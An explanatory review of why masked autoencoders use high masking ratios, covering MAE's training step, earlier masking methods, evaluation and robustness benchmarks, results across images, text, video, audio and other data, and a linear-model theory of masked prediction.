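# Why very high masking ratios help masked autoencoders learn robust image representations

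## How a masked autoencoder is trained and how its features are tested

A masked autoencoder is a neural network that learns from images without labels. A program hides most of each image, and the network predicts the missing pixels from the rest. The predicted pixels are of little use, so researchers keep only the encoder, the part of the network that processes the visible pixels. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, called features, which are a good starting point for other tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph or tracing its outline.

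In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced the design now usually called MAE. They hid 75% of each image, a fraction called the masking ratio, whereas earlier work on images had hidden half or less. They reasoned that images are repetitive, so if only a little is missing, the network can fill the gap by extending nearby colours and lines without learning anything about objects. Whether that reasoning is right depends partly on details of the training procedure and partly on which test one uses to judge the features.

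### One training step

The program divides a photograph cropped to 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. This gives a grid of 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

The network is a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches and uses attention to pass information between them. A linear projection first turns each patch into a vector called a token. The program then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid, because the network would otherwise have no information about where each patch belongs.

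The program then masks the image by shuffling the 196 tokens and dropping the last three quarters, which removes 147 and leaves 49. Every patch is equally likely to be removed, which avoids a bias towards hiding the middle of the picture. The program draws a new mask each time it processes the same photograph.

The 49 remaining tokens go through the encoder. In most of He and colleagues' experiments, the encoder was ViT-Large, a stack of 24 Transformer blocks with 1,024 numbers per token. Each block performs a round of attention, then applies a small network to every token. The encoder receives no input for the hidden patches, not even a placeholder, which affects both accuracy and the amount of computation needed.

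The placeholders enter afterwards, in the decoder, a smaller network of eight blocks with 512 numbers per token. The decoder takes all 196 tokens, which are the 49 encoded ones, back in their original places, and 147 copies of a single learned vector, the mask token. The program again adds position vectors, which at this point are the only difference between one mask token and another. Attention then carries information from the visible patches to the masked positions, and a last linear layer turns each token into 768 numbers, the predicted pixels of that patch.

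Write *M* for the set of hidden patches, *x_j* for the true pixels of patch *j* and *x̂_j* for the guess. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the mean squared error over the hidden patches:

$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M}\frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_j - x_j \rVert^2, \qquad |M| = 147$$

The sum leaves out the 49 visible patches, so the decoder is not trained to reproduce them, and its output for those patches is worse. He and colleagues say they left them out because it worked. Including all the pixels lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

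*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) defines the same loss as a sum over hidden patches instead of an average. At a fixed masking ratio, the two differ only by a constant factor. The difference matters when comparing ratios, because a sum grows as more patches are hidden and an average does not. *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) still uses the hidden-only loss in its mathematical model of masked autoencoders. However, it hides each input value independently at random, so its masking ratio holds only on average, whereas MAE's is exact.

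In a common variation, the decoder predicts normalised pixels instead of raw ones. The target is then (*x_j* − *μ_j*)/*σ_j*, where *μ_j* and *σ_j* are the mean and standard deviation of the pixels in patch *j*. For a patch of nearly uniform blue sky, guessing the right blue brings the raw-pixel error close to zero. Normalisation removes the overall colour and gives the remaining faint texture the same contrast as the texture of a face or a fence. He and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by roughly half a percentage point on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

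Training repeats this step for every image in ImageNet, 800 times in most of their experiments and 1,600 times for the models they compare with other methods. They then discard the decoder and give the encoder all 196 patches of each image, although it never received more than 49 at once during training.

### Masking before MAE

The link between masking and robustness is older than MAE. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) set a random fraction of the pixels to zero in small images of handwritten digits and simple shapes, then trained a network to restore the originals. They argued that the stable structure in an image depends on many pixels together, so a good representation should be recoverable from some of them. For each of eight classification tasks, they chose the fraction that did best on validation data,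 which was always between 10% and 40%. They also noticed that individual units in the network became sensitive to larger structures in the image when more pixels were zeroed, which is an early version of the argument for heavy masking.

In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) argued that this kind of damage is too local, because scattered missing pixels can be inferred from their neighbours. They instead removed large regions, while leaving at least three-quarters of the image visible, and computed the squared error only on the missing part, as MAE later did. They first removed a single central square, but the network learned low-level features tied to the hole's fixed border, and these generalised poorly to whole images. Removing random blocks or random shapes worked much better.

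The more direct model for MAE was BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a Transformer trained to predict hidden words and word fragments, which made up 15% of a text. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute the difference between BERT's 15% and MAE's 75% to information density: each word in a sentence carries a lot of meaning, so even a few gaps are hard to fill, while a missing image patch usually resembles the patches around it.

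That contrast looks less clear than it did in 2021. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that masking 40% of the text worked better than 15% for a large BERT-style model, while 20% was best for a medium-large model and 15% for the smallest one tested. Even at 80%, the large model kept about 95% of its performance on later tasks, although it predicted the masked words very poorly. The 15% figure seems to have been partly a convention, and a model's accuracy at filling gaps is a poor guide to the quality of its features.

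They also pointed out that the masking ratio sets both how much of the input is missing and how many predictions the model has to make. In their text experiments, hiding 40% of the text but having the model predict only half of the hidden words lowered accuracy on a standard inference test from 84.5% to 83.7%. Hiding less text while keeping the number of predictions fixed mostly raised scores. An image experiment that varies only the masking ratio changes both quantities, so it cannot separate their effects.

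The early Transformer experiments on images stayed close to BERT. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), shrank photographs to as little as 32 by 32 pixels and hid 15% of the pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, includes a preliminary experiment that corrupted 50% of the patches and predicted the average colour of each. Bao, Dong and colleagues, in *BEiT* (2021), hid about 40% of the patches, in blocks of at least 16. They predicted a code for each patch, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 that a separate network had learned, because they thought predicting pixels would waste the network's capacity on fine detail. He and colleagues give the range for these three predecessors as 20% to 50%, which is slightly off because Chen and colleagues hid only 15%.

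### Testing the features

A network that fills in missing pixels well may or may not have useful features, so researchers test the encoder separately, with labelled images.

In **linear probing**, researchers freeze the encoder and train only a linear classifier on its output. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Chen and colleagues reason that good features should already separate the classes, and that a classifier this simple can do little to separate them itself. However, the test measures only information that a weighted sum can extract, so it may miss an encoder's ability to distinguish two breeds of dog if the features represent the difference in a more tangled form. The result also depends on which layer the features come from. In Chen and colleagues' models, the middle layers gave the best features, and using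 the last layer instead lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

**Nearest-neighbour evaluation** requires no training after the encoder is frozen. It finds the labelled images whose features are closest to those of a test image and takes a vote among their labels. Pathak and colleagues used an informal version, retrieving the nearest neighbours of an image region to see whether they showed similar things. Nearest-neighbour evaluation is stricter than linear probing in one respect, because a linear classifier can give zero weight to irrelevant features, such as those that track lighting, while a distance includes all of them. An encoder that does well on the probe but badly on nearest neighbours probably captures class information, but its features vary more with other properties of the images.

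**Fine-tuning** continues training on the labelled task with every weight free to change. People mostly use such models this way, so this test is the closest to practice. ViT-Large reached 84.9% on ImageNet after MAE pre-training and 50 passes of fine-tuning, against 82.5% for the same network trained on labels alone for 200 passes. But fine-tuning on more than a million labels changes the features that pre-training produced, which can hide large differences in how good those features were.

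Linear probing and fine-tuning can rank the same models differently. Chen and colleagues compared a model trained to predict masked pixels with one trained to predict the next pixel in sequence. The masked model was 6 points worse under linear probing on ImageNet but slightly better after fine-tuning, 66.5% to 66.3%. Someone who used only linear probing would therefore have rejected the masked model.

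He and colleagues proposed a compromise, partial fine-tuning, which updates only the encoder's last few blocks. Fine-tuning a single block of ViT-Large raised accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, so the encoder had learned a good deal that a linear classifier could use only after this small adjustment. A claim that some masking ratio is "best" means little unless it specifies the test, because fine-tuned accuracy depends on the ratio much less than probing accuracy does.

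### What "robust" can mean

The word covers at least four different properties in this literature, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The loosest use of "robust" refers to **transfer to new tasks**. Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders to detect objects, label every pixel of a scene, and identify species of plants and animals. Good results on these tasks show that the features are general, but provide little evidence of how well the network handles unexpected inputs, because it is trained on labelled images from each task before being tested.

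Under **natural distribution shift** it gets no such help. Researchers fine-tune the network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, change nothing further, and test it on real images from some other source. Five test sets come up repeatedly:

- ImageNet-v2 is a fresh set of photographs whose makers tried to repeat the original ImageNet collection procedure. The shift is mild.
- ObjectNet has photographs of household objects in odd positions, from odd angles and against unusual backgrounds.
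- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, pieces of embroidery and the like, in 200 ImageNet classes. These are a real departure because, as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) notes, the instructions to the original ImageNet annotators ruled out paintings and drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) explains the restriction to 200 classes partly by label noise: few people can tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.
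- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 drawings covering all 1,000 classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) treats it as, in content, a subset of ImageNet-R, so good scores on both are not quite two independent findings.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in 200 classes, according to *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).

Scores on the last of these need careful interpretation. Its makers took photographs from iNaturalist and Flickr and kept those that a ResNet-50 network got wrong. *REALM* (2023) reports a score of 0.1% for a ResNet-50 variant, close to what the selection guarantees. A different kind of network can score far higher simply because it makes different mistakes, so comparing two Vision Transformers is more informative than looking at either score alone.

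**Corruption robustness** concerns damage to the image itself. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to test this. It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to the ImageNet test images, each at five levels of severity. These are everyday defects, unlike adversarial attacks, which are designed to fool a particular network.

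The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. An earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), sets it out. Let *E*(*s*, *c*) be the network's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E(s,c)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{\text{AlexNet}}(s,c)}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

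AlexNet, an older convolutional network, serves as the baseline so that corruptions that are hard for every model do not dominate the average. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so a score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet and 50 means half as many. Lower scores are better, unlike the accuracy scores on the other test sets.

The mCE depends partly on accuracy on clean images, which is a flaw when judging whether pre-training improves robustness. If two networks each lose 25 points of accuracy when images are blurred, the one that was better on clean images gets the lower mCE. The 2018 paper therefore also defines a relative version, which subtracts the error on clean images from both the numerator and the denominator. Versions of the benchmark also differ. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) counts 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and *CEB Improves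 Model Robustness* (2020) warns that research groups have used slightly different processing, so small gaps between scores from different papers may mean nothing.

**Occlusion robustness** is the ability to recognise an object when part of it is out of view. Testers cover a block of the image or delete patches, and measure how accuracy falls as more of the image is removed. This is the closest of the four to what Vincent and colleagues had in mind in 2008. It is also where a masked autoencoder has the most obvious advantage, because it trains only on images with most of the patches missing. Doing well on this test is not by itself a reason to expect the model to do well on sketches or in fog.

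Kaiming He and colleagues tested MAE on ImageNet-A, -R, -Sketch and -C, but not on ImageNet-v2, ObjectNet or occluded images. They first fine-tuned the models with ImageNet labels, so the scores reflect both pre-training and fine-tuning.

### 75% and 90% are different claims

A masking ratio described as "very high" or "extremely high" can be 75% or 90%. Masking 90% of the input hides only a fifth more than masking 75%, but leaves 40% as much visible.

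| Masking ratio | Hidden patches (of 196) | Visible patches | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 29 | 167 | The text ratio of Devlin and colleagues, applied to an image |
| 38% | 75 | 121 | The upper limit in Bao and colleagues |
| 50% | 98 | 98 | *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* |
| 75% | 147 | 49 | The default of He and colleagues |
| 80% | 157 | 39 | Sample reconstructions in He and colleagues |
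| 90% | about 176 | about 20 | |

Raising the masking ratio from 75% to 90% hides only about 29 more patches, the same number as raising it from zero to 15%, but it removes three fifths of the patches the encoder had left. In a photograph of a dog, several of 49 scattered patches will probably show part of the dog, while 20 patches may miss a small dog entirely. The network then couldn't restore the dog, however much it had learned about dogs in general.

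A result at 75% masking is not necessarily evidence for masking 90%. If the network always learned more from harder prediction, 90% should produce better features. But if masking helps by removing the easy hints that neighbouring patches supply, the benefit could stop growing well before 90%, once most hidden patches have few visible neighbours left.

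## The case that heavy masking forces the model to learn objects and scenes

Kaiming He and colleagues argue that 75% masking works because it prevents the network from simply filling each gap from neighboring pixels, so it has to infer what the picture shows. They only hypothesize that this leads to useful features, and this part of the argument has the least direct evidence.

### The argument step by step

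When a photograph of a dog on a lawn is missing a single patch, a model can largely fill in the gap without knowing anything about dogs. If the gap is in the lawn, all the surrounding patches are grass, and blending their colours gives a close guess. If the gap is along the dog's back, the outline enters on one side and leaves on the other, and joining the two ends recovers most of the patch.

Once blending and joining have removed most of the error, the remaining error is mostly in fine detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. Recognising the dog would hardly reduce that error, so training does little to make the features represent the dog.

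Hiding three quarters of the patches at random leaves many gaps several patches wide, and blending the surrounding visible patches across them produces a smear. Suppose the visible patches include an ear, part of a paw and some grass. A person who recognises a dog from these fragments can guess where the head and legs are and roughly what colour they are. A network that encodes similar knowledge will make smaller errors than one that only blends, so training favours it.

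The knowledge also has to end up in the encoder, because researchers discard the decoder after pretraining. A decoder could in principle do the recognising, but He and colleagues used a small one that needs less than a tenth of the encoder's computation per token. An even smaller, single-block decoder gave almost the same fine-tuned accuracy (84.8% against 84.9%).

"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" tests a network trained at 75% masking on images with even more hidden. The reconstructions differed from the originals but were plausible, and the paper argues that extending lines and textures could not complete objects and scenes in this way. That seems right, and it suggests that the network uses context from distant parts of the image. The result doesn't show whether this ability is what makes the features useful for other tasks.

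### How isolated a hidden patch is

The shortcut disappears quickly as the masking ratio *r* rises. A patch away from the image border has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. If the program hides each one independently with probability *r*, the chance that all eight are hidden is *r*⁸.

Blending works best between two known points, so it is also useful to calculate the chance that a patch has visible neighbours on opposite sides. The eight neighbours form four opposite pairs (left and right, above and below, and the two diagonals). Both members of a pair are visible with probability (1 − *r*)², so at least one pair is visible with probability 1 − (1 − (1 − *r*)²)⁴.

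| Masking ratio | Visible neighbours, on average | No visible neighbour | Visible patches on two opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.8 | almost never | 99% |
| 40% | 4.8 | 0.07% | 83% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.4% | 68% |
| 75% | 2.0 | 10% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 43% | 4% |

If each patch were masked independently with 75% probability, a hidden patch away from the border would have a 10% chance of having all eight neighbours hidden too. MAE hides an exact number of patches, which lowers this chance to 9.4%. The 52 patches along the border have fewer neighbours, so all of their neighbours are hidden more often.

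Raising the masking ratio from 50% to 75% makes it about 25 times as common for a hidden patch to have no visible neighbors. Still, at 75%, nine in ten interior hidden patches touch at least one visible patch, so the statement by He and colleagues that heavy random masking "largely eliminates redundancy" is too strong for their own default ratio. The argument is stronger if the shortcut is blending visible patches from opposite sides of a hidden one. That is possible for about two thirds of hidden patches at 50% masking and for less than a quarter at 75%.

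In *GMML is All you Need*, Atito, Awais and Kittler (2022) deliberately hid connected groups of patches, because a single patch rarely corresponds to anything meaningful while a group may cover part of an object. They note that hiding a very high share of patches at random has much the same effect, since the hidden patches inevitably join up. Corrupting 40% to 70% of the image worked best for them, which is lower than MAE's 75%, as one would expect if wide gaps are what matters. However, the comparison with MAE is loose, because they used a small network and 5% of ImageNet, and filled the gaps with noise or pieces of other photographs.

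### The 2021 sweep of masking ratios

Kaiming He and colleagues pre-trained ViT-Large on ImageNet-1K at a range of masking ratios, for 800 passes through the data each, and evaluated each encoder by linear probing and by fine-tuning.

Linear probing accuracy rose steadily from 54.6% at the lowest masking ratio tested to 73.5% at 75% masking, then fell at higher ratios. Fine-tuned accuracy varied much less. Ratios from 40% to 80% all worked well, and at every ratio tested, fine-tuned accuracy exceeded the 82.5% that the same network reached when trained on labels alone.

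The linear probing result is what we would expect if the argument is right. The 19-point gain is large, and it came even though heavier masking gave the encoder fewer patches to learn from in each pass. A higher ratio also means more predictions per image, so the sweep does not isolate the cause, but it is good evidence that heavy masking makes object classes easier to identify from the features.

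The fine-tuning results are harder to reconcile with the claim that heavy masking forces the model to learn objects and scenes. At 40% masking, more than four fifths of interior hidden patches lie between visible ones, so the shortcut is almost fully available. Yet after fine-tuning, a network pre-trained at this ratio is nearly as accurate as one pre-trained at 75%. The lightly masked network may also learn about objects, but in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, or fine-tuning may supply what pre-training did not. The sweep cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a network can reach about the same accuracy without heavy masking.

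Results were similar in a later comparison with a smaller network. Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*, pre-trained ViT-Base for 150 passes and fine-tuned it for 100. Accuracy was 81.80% after masking 50%, 81.97% after 75% and 81.20% after 90%. The gap between 50% and 75% is about 85 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which is weak evidence that 75% is better. The drop from 75% to 90% is more than four times as large.

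Because of that drop, the argument also depends on enough of the image staying visible for the network to recognise what is in it. This is a reasonable assumption, but it implies only that the best ratio is somewhere in the middle, so a best ratio of 60% would have fitted the argument just as well.

### Transfer to detection, segmentation and species recognition

ImageNet accuracy is a narrow test of whether a network has learned about objects and scenes, because each photograph has a single label. COCO and ADE20K test this more directly. On COCO, the network has to find each object in an everyday scene and trace its outline. On ADE20K, it has to label every pixel of a scene, including the walls, sky and floor.

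He and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders on COCO and ADE20K and compared them with the same networks pre-trained on ImageNet with labels. They also ran BEiT, Bao and colleagues' method, which hides about 40% of each image. The COCO scores are average precision, which measures how well the predicted boxes or outlines match the true ones. The ADE20K score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

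| Task | Network | Pre-trained with labels | BEiT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, boxes | ViT-Base | 47.9 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
| COCO, boxes | ViT-Large | 49.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| COCO, outlines | ViT-Base | 42.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| COCO, outlines | ViT-Large | 43.9 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| ADE20K | ViT-Base | 47.4 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| ADE20K | ViT-Large | 49.9 | 53.3 | 53.6 |

MAE beats pre-training with labels in every row, and by more with the larger network. This is strong evidence that its features carry information about where objects are and how far they extend, but weak evidence about the masking ratio, because every MAE encoder in the comparison was trained at 75%. BEiT masks roughly half as much of each image, yet it gets within 0.3 points of MAE on every task with ViT-Large. The two methods differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison (BEiT's codes came from a network trained on 250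 million additional images, for example), but the result makes it hard to argue that good transfer requires masking 75%.

The results on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals sorted by species, compare MAE with the best earlier published results, not with a matching network pre-trained on labels. On the 2018 version, the previous best accuracy was 81.2%. ViT-Large with MAE reached 80.1%, and the larger ViT-Huge reached 83.0%, or 86.8% with images of 448 by 448 pixels. Much of the improvement over the previous best therefore came from a larger network and larger images. The results do show that MAE keeps improving as the network grows.

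### Best ratios for other kinds of data

If heavy masking works by removing redundancy, the best masking ratio should be higher for data that is more repetitive than photographs and lower for data that is denser in information.

Text broadly fits this pattern. The best masking ratios in Wettig and colleagues' experiments were 15% to 40%, well below the 75% for images. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) tested ratios of 20% to 50% on models of up to a billion parameters and found no single best value. More masking consistently helped with document retrieval, while smaller models did better with less masking on tasks such as finding names in a sentence. Text also has local shortcuts. If only the first word of "Hong Kong" is hidden, the model can guess it from the second. Wettig and colleagues calculated that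 random masking is eight times as likely to hide the whole of such a phrase at 40% as at 15%, much as heavier masking isolates patches in an image.

Video provides the strongest support for the argument. In *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners*, Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2022) applied MAE to 16-frame clips. Masking 90% worked best and 95% came close, while 75% and 50% did worse even though the encoder received more of each clip. Kaiming He, first author of the original MAE paper, was one of the researchers, so this is not an independent test of the hypothesis. However, the 90% optimum is roughly what a simple calculation would suggest.

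Each clip becomes 8 time steps of 196 patches. If nothing moved, each position would show the same content at all 8 steps, and with 90% masking the chance of seeing it at least once would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. A motionless clip with 90% masked would therefore reveal as much as a photograph with 43% masked. Making the clip as hard as a photograph with 75% masked would require a masking ratio *r* such that *r*⁸ = 0.75, or about 96%. Real clips contain some motion and therefore less repetition, so the best ratio should be between 75% and 96%.

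*MGMAE* (2023) found that a masking ratio of 85% worked best for video when the masks follow the motion. Its explanation is that backgrounds are wide and simple, and that with less masking the network can copy texture from another part of the same large object.

**Audio** fits too, though the best masking ratio depends on the type of sound. Researchers usually convert sound into a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other. *An overview of neural architectures for self-supervised audio representation learning* (2025) gives 50% to 80% as the usual range, and *Masked Autoencoders that Listen* (2022) found 80% best. *Masked Modeling Duo* (2022) used linear probing to compare types of sound and found that 80% was best for environmental sounds, 70% for music and 60% for speech. The suggested reason is that a humming air conditioner or a held note is easy to continue,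 while speech moves quickly from one sound to the next.

This comparison keeps the method the same, but it varies the type of sound, and so its density, only in the evaluation tasks and not in the pre-training. Each task used the same pre-trained networks, and the best masking ratio depended on what they had to recognise. The result is therefore stronger evidence about which features each task needs than about how repetitive the training data was.

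Two **remote sensing** studies found very different amounts of masking to be best. *A General Purpose Spectral Foundational Model for Both Proximal and Remote Sensing* (2025) used hyperspectral images, which record many narrow wavelength bands at every point. It kept the spatial masking ratio at 75% and varied the share of bands hidden. Hiding about 96% of the data in total was best on two of three datasets, and hiding almost 99% was best on the third. Bernuzzi, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *WaveMAE*, compared masking ratios of 60%, 75% and 90% on satellite images with 13 bands, and 75% was best on four of five datasets. Its lead over 90% was mostly smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Its lead over 60% was clear mainly on a dataset of oil spills and marine debris, where the score was 52.3 with 75% masking and 44.6 with 60%.

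The masks probably explain much of the difference. Bernuzzi and colleagues masked every band at each chosen position, so the network couldn't fill in one band from another at the same spot. It could exploit only repetition across space, and the best ratio was the same as for photographs.

Brain perfusion maps, which are three-dimensional scans of blood flow, do not fit the redundancy argument. In *ICHOR*, Beltran-Urbano, Li and colleagues (2026) divided each map into 512 cubes. An interior cube has 26 neighbours, so even at 75% masking the chance that all of them are hidden is about 0.06%. If the argument held, the best masking ratio would be higher than for photographs, but 50% worked best.

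The model had to distinguish 103 cognitively healthy people from 44 with impairment and signs of Alzheimer's disease. Its score was the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. The AUC was 76.7% after masking 25%, 78.9% after 50% and 71.9% after 75%. With groups this small, an AUC near 79% has a standard error of roughly four points, so the result is suggestive at best. Two features of the scans might also explain why the result doesn't fit the argument. Their signal is weak, so neighbouring cubes may help less in predicting a masked one than neighbouring patches do in a photograph. Each cube also spans an eighth of the volume's width, so even adjacent cubes are fairly far apart.

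Such excuses are easy to find because few of these comparisons measure redundancy separately from the best ratio. For example, *A cross-modal pre-training framework with video data for improving performance and generalization* (2025) studies fibre-optic cables used as vibration sensors. The best ratio was 50% for plots of the signal over time and distance, but 90% after a mathematical transform had added a frequency axis. The transform adds no information, and the paper infers from the higher ratio that the data now appears more redundant to the network. That may well be true, but it is circular to then use redundancy to explain the higher ratio. For some data, it is also hard to say in advance what the argument predicts. Dong and colleagues found that masking 25% of the values worked better on average than 10% or 50% for measurements of gene activity in single cells, and it is not obvious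 whether such data is more or less repetitive than speech.

The best masking ratio also varies when the data stays the same. Dong and colleagues trained convolutional networks of three sizes on photographs of celebrity faces, and the best ratio rose with network size, from 60% to 70% to 80%. The larger text models of Wettig and colleagues likewise did best with heavier masking. Redundancy probably explains why video needs more masking than text, but it cannot explain these differences between models trained on the same data, which are larger than the difference between photographs and video.

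### Why a hard task need not be a semantic one

The weakest step in the argument is from "the network cannot copy neighbouring patches" to "the network must recognise objects". Heavy masking makes the task harder, but whether the task then requires more knowledge of objects depends on where the extra difficulty comes from.

Let *x* be the true pixels of a hidden patch, *v* the visible patches and *x̂*(*v*) the network's prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

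$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}(v) - x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}(v) - \mathbb{E}[x \mid v] \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x \mid v] \rVert^2$$

Reconstruction error has two parts. The first is the gap between the model's guess and the best possible guess, which training can reduce. The second is the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible guess. When 90% of a picture of a pebble beach is hidden, almost all the error is of the second kind. The best prediction is a grey-brown average, which a network can learn without learning anything about pebbles. The argument that heavy masking forces the model to learn objects works only if heavier masking increases the part of the error that knowledge of objects would reduce, and a sweep of masking ratios does not measure this.

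A network can also use distant context to reduce its error with little recognition of objects, and might still be unable to tell a dog from a calf. Brightness, the position of the horizon and the typical colours at the top and bottom of a photograph all help it predict a patch with no visible neighbours. It can also copy texture from elsewhere on a large surface, the shortcut described in *MGMAE*.

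MAE evidently learns more than that, since a linear classifier on its features picks the right one of 1,000 classes 73.5% of the time. But the network trained with the least masking in the sweep already reached 54.6%, compared with 0.1% for guessing, so it had learned a good deal about object classes even with the shortcut available. Heavy masking improved accuracy substantially, but it can't be the only source of this knowledge.

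A harder reconstruction task does not by itself produce better features. When He and colleagues masked large blocks instead of scattered patches, still hiding 75% of the image, training loss rose and accuracy fell.

Low reconstruction error is not a reliable sign of good features either. Beltran-Urbano and colleagues found that reconstructions of brain maps looked sharper as the training ratio rose to 75%, but diagnostic accuracy peaked at 50%. Wettig and colleagues trained a text model at 80% masking that had useful features even though it predicted hidden words poorly. Its uncertainty about each hidden word was roughly equivalent to a choice among more than 1,000 equally likely words, compared with 18 at 15% masking.

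## The case that predicting hidden content matters more than how much is hidden

If a harder reconstruction task does not reliably produce better features, masking may help simply because the network has to predict values it did not receive. Hiding even a little of the image would then change what training rewards, and the exact share hidden would matter less. Medina Moreira and colleagues support this view by proving, in a mathematical model, that masked prediction finds a useful feature that ordinary reconstruction misses.

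### A model with one shared feature and unequal noise

Each sample in the model is a list of *d* numbers, called coordinates, which stand in for the pixels of an image. A single hidden quantity changes from sample to sample and shifts all the coordinates together. Each coordinate also has noise of its own, and some are much noisier than others. Coordinate *i* of sample *μ* is

$$x_{\mu i} = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{d}}\,\lambda_\mu u_i + \sqrt{\gamma_i}\,z_{\mu i}$$

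*λ_μ* is the hidden quantity, *u_i* is how strongly and in which direction it shifts coordinate *i*, and *β* is the signal strength. Each *z_μi* is an independent standard normal draw, and *γ_i* is the noise variance in coordinate *i*, which is the same for every sample and averages 1 across coordinates. Statisticians call this a spiked model because one direction, *u*, stands out from the noise.

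The shared feature is almost undetectable in any single coordinate. With 2,000 coordinates and *β* = 1, it contributes on average 1/2,000 as much variance as the noise, so a learner can detect it only by adding up many coordinates with suitable weights. The label to predict later is the sign of *λ*, so a learner that finds *u* can use it to predict the label.

The learner is close to the smallest possible autoencoder. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates, with hidden ones set to zero, then multiplies that sum by the same weights to reconstruct the coordinates. Its score is the absolute cosine similarity between the weights and *u*, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 if the learner has learned nothing about *u*.

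### Total variance against shared variation

Let *r* be the direction of the weights, scaled to length 1, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the data. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. When the learner receives and reconstructs every coordinate, it can reduce the squared error by at most *r*ᵀΣ*r*, the variance of the data along *r*. Training therefore selects the direction of greatest variance, as does principal component analysis (PCA).

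With masking, a coordinate can no longer help to reconstruct itself. If it is visible, the loss ignores it, and if it is hidden, the learner has no access to its value. Coordinate *i* helps to predict coordinate *j* only when *i* is visible and *j* is hidden, which happens with probability *ρ*(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the masking ratio. The terms of the loss that reward the learner are then

$$\text{unmasked: } r^\top \Sigma\, r \qquad\qquad \text{masked: } \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\, r$$

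Subtracting the diagonal removes each coordinate's own variance and leaves only the covariances between different coordinates.

Suppose there are three coordinates. The first two have variance 1.5 each and covariance 1, and the third is independent of them with variance 5:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The shared direction puts equal weight on the first two coordinates and none on the third.

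| Training task | Reward for the shared direction | Reward for the third coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct everything | 2.5 | 5 |
| Predict hidden values, 50% masked | 0.25 | 0 |
| Predict hidden values, 75% masked | 0.19 | 0 |
| Predict hidden values, 90% masked | 0.09 | 0 |

Ordinary reconstruction uses its one feature to encode the third coordinate, which has the most variance but doesn't help predict the other two. In masked prediction, when only one of the first two coordinates is visible, the best prediction for the other is two thirds of the visible value, which reduces the expected squared error from 1.5 to 0.83. The full loss also penalizes large or noisy predictions, and any weight on the third coordinate increases that penalty without improving any prediction.

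### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 of the paper extends this to high-dimensional data. It assumes that *λ* and the entries of *u* follow normal distributions, and that the noise variances average 1, never fall below some positive number and have a finite mean square. The autoencoder is linear, and its loss averages over all possible masks, which corresponds to drawing a fresh mask every time. The number of samples *n* and the number of coordinates *d* grow in proportion, with *α* = *n*/*d*, while the signal strength and the masking ratio stay fixed. The masking ratio can be anything strictly between 0 and 1.

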